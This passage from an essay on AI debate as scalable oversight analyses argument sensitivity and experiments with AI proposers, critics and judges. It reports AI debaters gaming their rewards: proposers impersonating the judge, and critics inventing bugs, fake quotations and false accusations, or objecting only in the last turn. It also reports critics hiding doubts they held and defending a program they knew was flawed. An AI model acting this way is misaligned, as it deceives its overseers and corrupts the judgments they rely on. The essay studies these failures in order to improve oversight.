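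This protects against accidental errors but not against a proposer that chooses where to lie. The proposer can overturn the conclusion by giving false answers about only three of the 50 sources, all for the same step. The objector would pick one of those three 6% of the time, compared with 10% if each step had one source and one were false. The sensitivity therefore rises from 10 to 16.7.

Adding votes to the steps of any chain can't make the chain less sensitive, because sensitivities multiply when one rule for combining answers sits inside another, and the sensitivity of a vote is never below 1. The repeated questions that Chen and colleagues suggest have the same limitation if the result depends on every answer.

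Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that enough independent evidence for each step makes an argument stable under the original definition of stability. That definition, based on conditional probabilities, didn't allow for several sources failing together. The measure used by Li and colleagues does, because a dishonest proposer can cause such joint failures.

More evidence does help if it replaces the chain. Suppose a proposer has a ten-step argument from chemistry that a drug is harmless. Its sensitivity is 10. If the proposer can instead cite 99 clinics that have used the drug, and at least 66 of them saw no harm, the sensitivity is below 4. Each clinic's record bears directly on the conclusion, so no single record matters much. Some true claims, such as most theorems, don't have evidence like this.

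The agreed rule also has to be sound. Sensitivity measures the danger from false subclaims, not whether a majority of clinics is a good guide to a drug's safety. If all the clinics used the same faulty test, most could report no harm from a dangerous drug. If the judge could see the fault in any single record, the objector's first pick would expose it. But if the fault is invisible in individual records, the proposer could win every debate.

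Even a slight tendency to fail together reduces the value of extra sources. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, applies a standard formula from statistics. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of c, n sources are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 99 clinics are worth about nine independent ones, and even at 0.01, no number of clinics is worth more than 100.

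Checking the sources one at a time doesn't reveal the correlation, because each may be wrong as often as an independent source would be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge would need to know something about where the evidence came from, and suggest that the debaters could debate this too. According to the post, the correlation could be estimated from a proposer's past debates, but a patient proposer could build up a clean record first.

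### Limits on length

Penalising arguments for having too many words or steps would be a simpler rule, and long arguments do give a proposer more places to hide an error. But the number of steps is a poor guide to how much depends on each one, as the following arguments show. Each has a single division, and the limits are 30 subclaims in one case and a sensitivity of 4 in the other.

| Argument | Subclaims | Sensitivity (ρ) | Limit of 30 subclaims | Limit of ρ = 4 |
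|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 99 | 3.88 | Refuse | Allow |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 99 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Three essential steps and 40 background remarks | 43 | 3 | Refuse | Allow |
| 20 essential steps | 20 | 20 | Allow | Refuse |

The background remarks don't affect the conclusion, so they get no weight in the calculation. But a limit on steps would encourage the proposer to leave them out, even if they helped the judge follow the argument. It would also encourage the proposer to cite fewer papers, which would make the argument from the literature less reliable. And a dishonest proposer could evade the limit by combining several assumptions into one step.

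Length limits can still help with a different problem, since judges may be swayed by length itself. Google DeepMind's researchers ran into this while preparing the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model solved mathematics problems, a critic argued that the solutions were wrong, and a weaker model judged. At first the critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer during training, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. Many of the solutions were correct, so the critic was often winning with a bad objection.

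The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. With these limits, the critic no longer dominated, and the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. The experiment shows that a length limit can stop a critic from winning by sheer volume. The researchers didn't limit the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a limit on the proposer would expose fragile arguments.

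The researchers found that the limits also stopped the critic from explaining itself fully, even when more detail might have helped the judge. An objector that has found a specific mistake in a calculation can often point it out in 50 words. An honest objector that can't locate the flaw may need far more room, because it has to explain why the conclusion is doubtful without a wrong line to quote.

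## What do AI critics and judges do when no error can be named?

Language models can have the same trouble as the people in the 2019 physics debates, who sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could write a criticism that pointed out the flaw. Even large models seemed to know things about flaws that they could not, or did not, put into their criticisms.

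A newer experiment suggests that stating a flaw convincingly is still harder than detecting one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a critic to assess solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. One version earned a reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another earned a reward only if it convinced a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, of the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

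The experiment doesn't measure the size of the gap, because the two rewards aren't comparable. The second critic may also have explained some mistakes well but failed to persuade the judge, which the researchers suspect was inconsistent or resistant to changing its judgment. Either way, in a debate the judge accepts a claim that the critic had identified as false.

### Critics that are free to agree

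Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, a model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The critic was allowed to agree, so the setup gave it no reason to bluff.

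For comparison, the judge also ruled after seeing only the answer, and after hearing the proposer defend it without a critic. Each cell below gives the false acceptances and then the false refusals, both as percentages of all answers.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | With the proposer's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
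| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

In the first three rows, hearing a critic as well as the proposer cut the judge's false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its false refusals. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong. The judge accepted roughly 60% of those after hearing only the proposer, and a third after a debate.

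The proposer's defence made the puzzle judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, false refusals fell from 21.0% to 2.5%, but false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. A single accuracy figure can hide this shift. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note that a judge who accepted every answer in the Opus experiment would be right 60.8% of the time without checking anything. They therefore score the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and average the two scores, a measure called macro-F1.

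A reader objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge just for accepting and refusing about equally often. Elasky and colleagues replied with a second measure, on which any judge who guesses at random scores zero, however often it accepts. Debate still did better on this measure in the cases where they had reported a benefit. Accuracy also rose, by about 11 points on the puzzles and 7.6 points on the larger Qwen model's programs.

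Debate didn't clearly help in the last two rows. The gpt-oss critic endorsed wrong programs in 17.3% of all cases, while the judge accepted them in only 13.0% when it saw the answer alone, so the critic could add little to the judge's own assessment. The judge also checked less for itself when a critic was present. It had checked the program in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only the proposer, but in only 31% after a debate. Claude Opus made these classifications from the transcripts and no person verified them, so only large differences are meaningful.

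Critics mostly erred by missing flaws, but some invented them. On the puzzles, correct answers that drew an objection made up fewer than 2% of all answers. The smaller Qwen critic objected to about one correct program in six. In one case, the larger Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the step that lowered a counter each time, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge who can't run the program faces the same problem with a mistake like this as with a bluff.

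Judges tended to go along with the critic. On programs, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, since critics are more likely to be wrong on those, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges were largely accepting what the critic said without checking it. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the larger pair's judge did its own checking in 98% of its correct verdicts after a debate.

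### Doubts that the critic withdrew

In one of the puzzle transcripts, the proposer's answer, a 20-by-20 grid, contained two copies of the 10-by-10 input, in opposite corners. The critic noticed the second copy and had good reason to doubt it, since a training example of the same size had nothing like it. But the critic couldn't work out what should be there instead, so it marked its own objection as refuted and agreed with the proposer.

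The judge could read the abandoned objection and pursued it. It found that each training output contained the input only once, and it rejected the answer, which had 165 wrong cells.

In a programming debate, the critic found a real bug but still defended the program. The program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of points so that the sizes of its branches added up to a given total. A tree with two points always has a total of 3, but the program also accepted 2. The critic worked this out while preparing its first speech. But it had already declared the program correct, and its instructions told it to keep defending its position, so its speech called the program fundamentally correct.

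The judge found a similar failing case with three points and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic's argument for the rejection, although both of the critic's speeches defended the program. The critic's reasoning appears in the transcript just before the first speech, so the judge may have read the argument there.

Elasky and colleagues chose both transcripts as examples of debate working well, so the transcripts don't show how often a judge takes up a doubt that the critic has dropped. In both, the judge was lucky that the doubt was on the record. A rule that lets critics report only proven errors would have kept it out.

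### Asking for a failing input

The programming judges were instructed to mark a program wrong only if they had a specific input on which it failed, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. This puts the burden of proof on the objector, as in the classic game.

The puzzle judges had nearly the opposite instructions. They had to work out the rule themselves before accepting an answer, and one confirmed mismatch was enough to reject it. Yet almost all their errors after debates were false acceptances. So a judge might not apply the burden of proof in its instructions, and developers would have to measure its errors to find out.

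None of the experiments described here changes only the default verdict. Elasky and colleagues came closest when they gave the programming judges a simpler prompt and reran only the judge's part of each debate. The simpler prompt left out the demand for a failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct", but it also left out the instructions to trace an example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased.

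With the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the simpler prompt raised macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 when only the proposer spoke. After debates, macro-F1 rose from 0.833 to 0.847, a difference small enough to be noise. With the gpt-oss judge, macro-F1 after debates fell from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because the judge formatted more of its verdicts wrongly. Elasky and colleagues don't report false acceptances and false refusals separately for this test, and the test can't show which of the four instructions mattered. An easy way to find out would be to change "correct" to "incorrect" in the advice about doubtful cases and judge the same transcripts again.

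Requiring a failing input also led judges to make inputs up. In one debate, the proposer and the critic agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten hidden tests. The judge decided that the program would overwrite the wrong item in a list under certain conditions, although the line just above the supposed bug prevented that. The judge then described two contradictory runs of the program, both wrong, and rejected it. So requiring a specific error doesn't prevent false refusals if nobody checks that the error is real.

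Another judge dismissed a real failing input. The gpt-oss critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was 0, but misreported what the program would print. The judge replied that the program had a special case for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In both debates, running the program once would have settled the matter.

The answer key can be wrong too. Elasky and colleagues found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming problems. One task asks for a series covering ten days, including both end dates, but its test checks for nine values. A judge that correctly accepts a program returning ten values is scored as having accepted a wrong one. In earlier debates on these tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute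 most of the increase to faulty tasks, and they left BigCodeBench out of their main experiments.

### Letting the debaters settle it

Debaters can try to resolve an objection themselves instead of leaving the judge to weigh it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer throughout. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step that divided them, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

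The judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from two models that hadn't seen each other's work, and 49.2% after debate. Most mistakes in this setting are both a false acceptance and a false refusal, because a judge who chooses the wrong answer also rejects the right one.

The judges contributed little to the collaborative result. The two models agreed on all but about a dozen questions, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the collaboration. Collaboration also had no benefit with stronger judges, who did about three points better after an ordinary debate.

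Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where one model gives up the right answer and both settle on a wrong one. GPT-4o switched from right to wrong in 36% of its recorded moves and from wrong to right in 50%. The models also tended to be confident when they were wrong. Their average Brier penalty for moves that left them with a wrong answer was about 0.5, twice the penalty for always reporting 50% confidence.

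The experiment doesn't record why a model conceded, but this protocol seems especially hard on a debater that suspects a flaw it can't locate. When asked for the crux, it can't name one, while the other model has a detailed argument to offer. If it concedes, the judge sees two experts agree and never learns that one had doubts. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the answer, so the results don't show what an objector could achieve by bluffing under the same rules.

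### Training critics to object

The critics described so far were not trained on the judge's verdicts, apart from those in DeepMind's side experiment. In the main experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one Gemini model learned to play both the proposer and the critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

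The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In the first, they told it to be an "honest broker" and to confirm that a solution was correct if it found no serious flaw. The second covered flaws that the critic can't locate. In it, they told the critic not to suggest that the solution was correct just because it had found nothing, since mistakes are hard to isolate and it might have missed one. Instead, the critic should point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking.

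Both critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did and instead picked at details in sound solutions. They changed because a critic earns nothing if it concedes and all eight votes go to the proposer, but earns 0.125 if it objects and wins one vote. Careful wording about honest doubt can't last through training if the critic earns more by objecting every time.

The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or claims that it hadn't justified, which could persuade the judge even when the critic hadn't identified a false step. In effect, this moved the burden of proof to the proposer, which could lose for leaving a true claim unsupported. The critic also objected to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

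Proposers also gained from claims that the judge didn't check, mainly when there was no critic. Without a critic, the proposer learned to write passages as if from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards could therefore keep rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the impersonation didn't appear, though the proposer still took shortcuts.

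When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the critic behaved worse, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. These accusations were specific, unlike a bluff that there is a flaw somewhere. A critic has no reason to be vague if the judge doesn't check its claims, and a specific false accusation may well be more persuasive. But the proposer can answer a specific accusation, and letting it reply made the weak judge's verdicts more accurate.

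DeepMind's researchers also tried letting the judge declare a draw. They report only that preliminary runs with draws, or with a critic that didn't learn, did about as well as, or worse than, training without a critic, and they give no separate figures for draws. They summarise the judge's performance as a single correlation between its verdicts and the truth, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances.

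In their blog post on the experiment, the researchers explain why they tolerate a dishonest critic. They compare it to a lawyer who must argue as strongly as possible for one side. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic only needs to make the proposer better. They are less comfortable with tricks such as writing in capitals about a catastrophic flaw, which they see as attempts to hack the judge. They worry that the length limits they used to control this hacking may also keep out substantive criticisms and cause the judge to miss subtle flaws.

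The proposer can learn from a judge who makes many false refusals. Suppose the critic attacks everything, and the judge accepts 40% of sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones. A sound solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a flawed one. In one of DeepMind's tests with a weak judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead the judge, and it kept inventing errors throughout training. The proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. But a company that used the judge in the first example to decide which solutions to act on would throw away 60% of the sound ones.

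The DeepMind paper discusses a similar experiment by another group, on easier mathematics problems. There too, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version, the critic first called the solution correct and attacked it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

### A doubt with a number attached

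Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied similar pressures without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was correct. Picking the best-scoring solution or criticism out of several, a method called best-of-N, imitates some of what a model would learn from training against that judge.

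The main tests used 28 problems, including programming tasks, ARC puzzles and Lean proofs. When the researchers picked the programs the judge rated highest without a critic, the judge's approval rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this decline. On the puzzles, picking the highest-rated answers without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points. Using the most effective criticisms instead of typical ones made no clear difference overall, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

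The results for single problems suggest one reason. The critic could most easily convince the judge that a program was wrong by working out a case in which it gave the wrong result, but this was at the limit of the critic's ability. Stronger criticisms helped on five of the ten programming problems, and the researchers noticed that these criticisms were better at finding such cases. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find one, and picking the most effective criticisms lowered accuracy.

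One problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer guessed a formula from a single example, and the formula was wrong. One critic tried several small cases, decided the formula matched all of them, and still insisted it couldn't be right in general. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic tried the same small cases but said the answer for a network with two arms of length one should be 4, while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate dropped to zero.

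The right answer for that network is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first end, then four more on average to reach the other. So the second critic had found a case where the formula fails, but its own figure was also wrong. The first critic correctly suspected the same flaw and checked the same case, but made a different arithmetic mistake that hid the error. The judge accepted the second critic's number without checking it, though a bluffing critic could have made up such a number for a correct program.

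Arcadia's critics had to object every time and couldn't reason privately first. They would often announce a flaw, realise it wasn't one, and move on to another. By the time a critic reached a real flaw, the judge had good reason to distrust the critic. Private reasoning would let a critic discard false leads before speaking, but the critic could also discard a sound suspicion it couldn't prove, as in the puzzle debate.

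### Checking the flaws that a critic reports

A critic rewarded only for the right verdict is free to invent reasons. Suppose a proof is wrong because of its fifth step. A critic that calls the proof wrong but blames a valid second step still gets the full reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this problem in training DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model released in November 2025. One model, the verifier, grades a proof and lists its flaws. A second check tests whether those flaws are real, and the verifier gets a smaller reward if they aren't.

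This should discourage the fabricated bugs and quotations that appeared in the other experiments. It also makes a correct verdict more useful to the reader, because the stated reason is more likely to be true. But it puts a burden of production on the verifier, which must supply a flaw that someone else can confirm. A verifier that correctly judges a proof to be flawed but can't locate the flaw is then in much the same position as one that invents a flaw.

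These rewards are simplified and are not DeepSeek's actual figures. Suppose a verifier earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, multiplied by a score from the second check. Reporting "no flaws found" automatically scores 1 on that check, while reporting a flaw without locating it scores only 0.1. If the verifier is 90% sure that the proof is wrong, saying so earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on average. Calling the proof sound earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the verifier does better by giving the verdict it thinks is probably false.

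A verifier trained this way would learn to keep quiet about doubts it can't locate, and the judge would see more obfuscated arguments wrongly accepted. If the second check scored unlocated doubts at 0.5 instead, the same verifier would score 0.45 by reporting its doubt. But a verifier only 70% sure of a flaw would also score higher by objecting, with 0.35 instead of 0.3, and on average three in ten of those objections would be to sound proofs.

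If a critic's verdict were scored separately from its explanation, the critic would not have to choose between hiding a doubt and inventing a flaw. DeepMind's first critic had no incentive to do either, because it was rewarded only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. But its training relied on an answer key, and nobody has one for the questions that debate is meant to settle.
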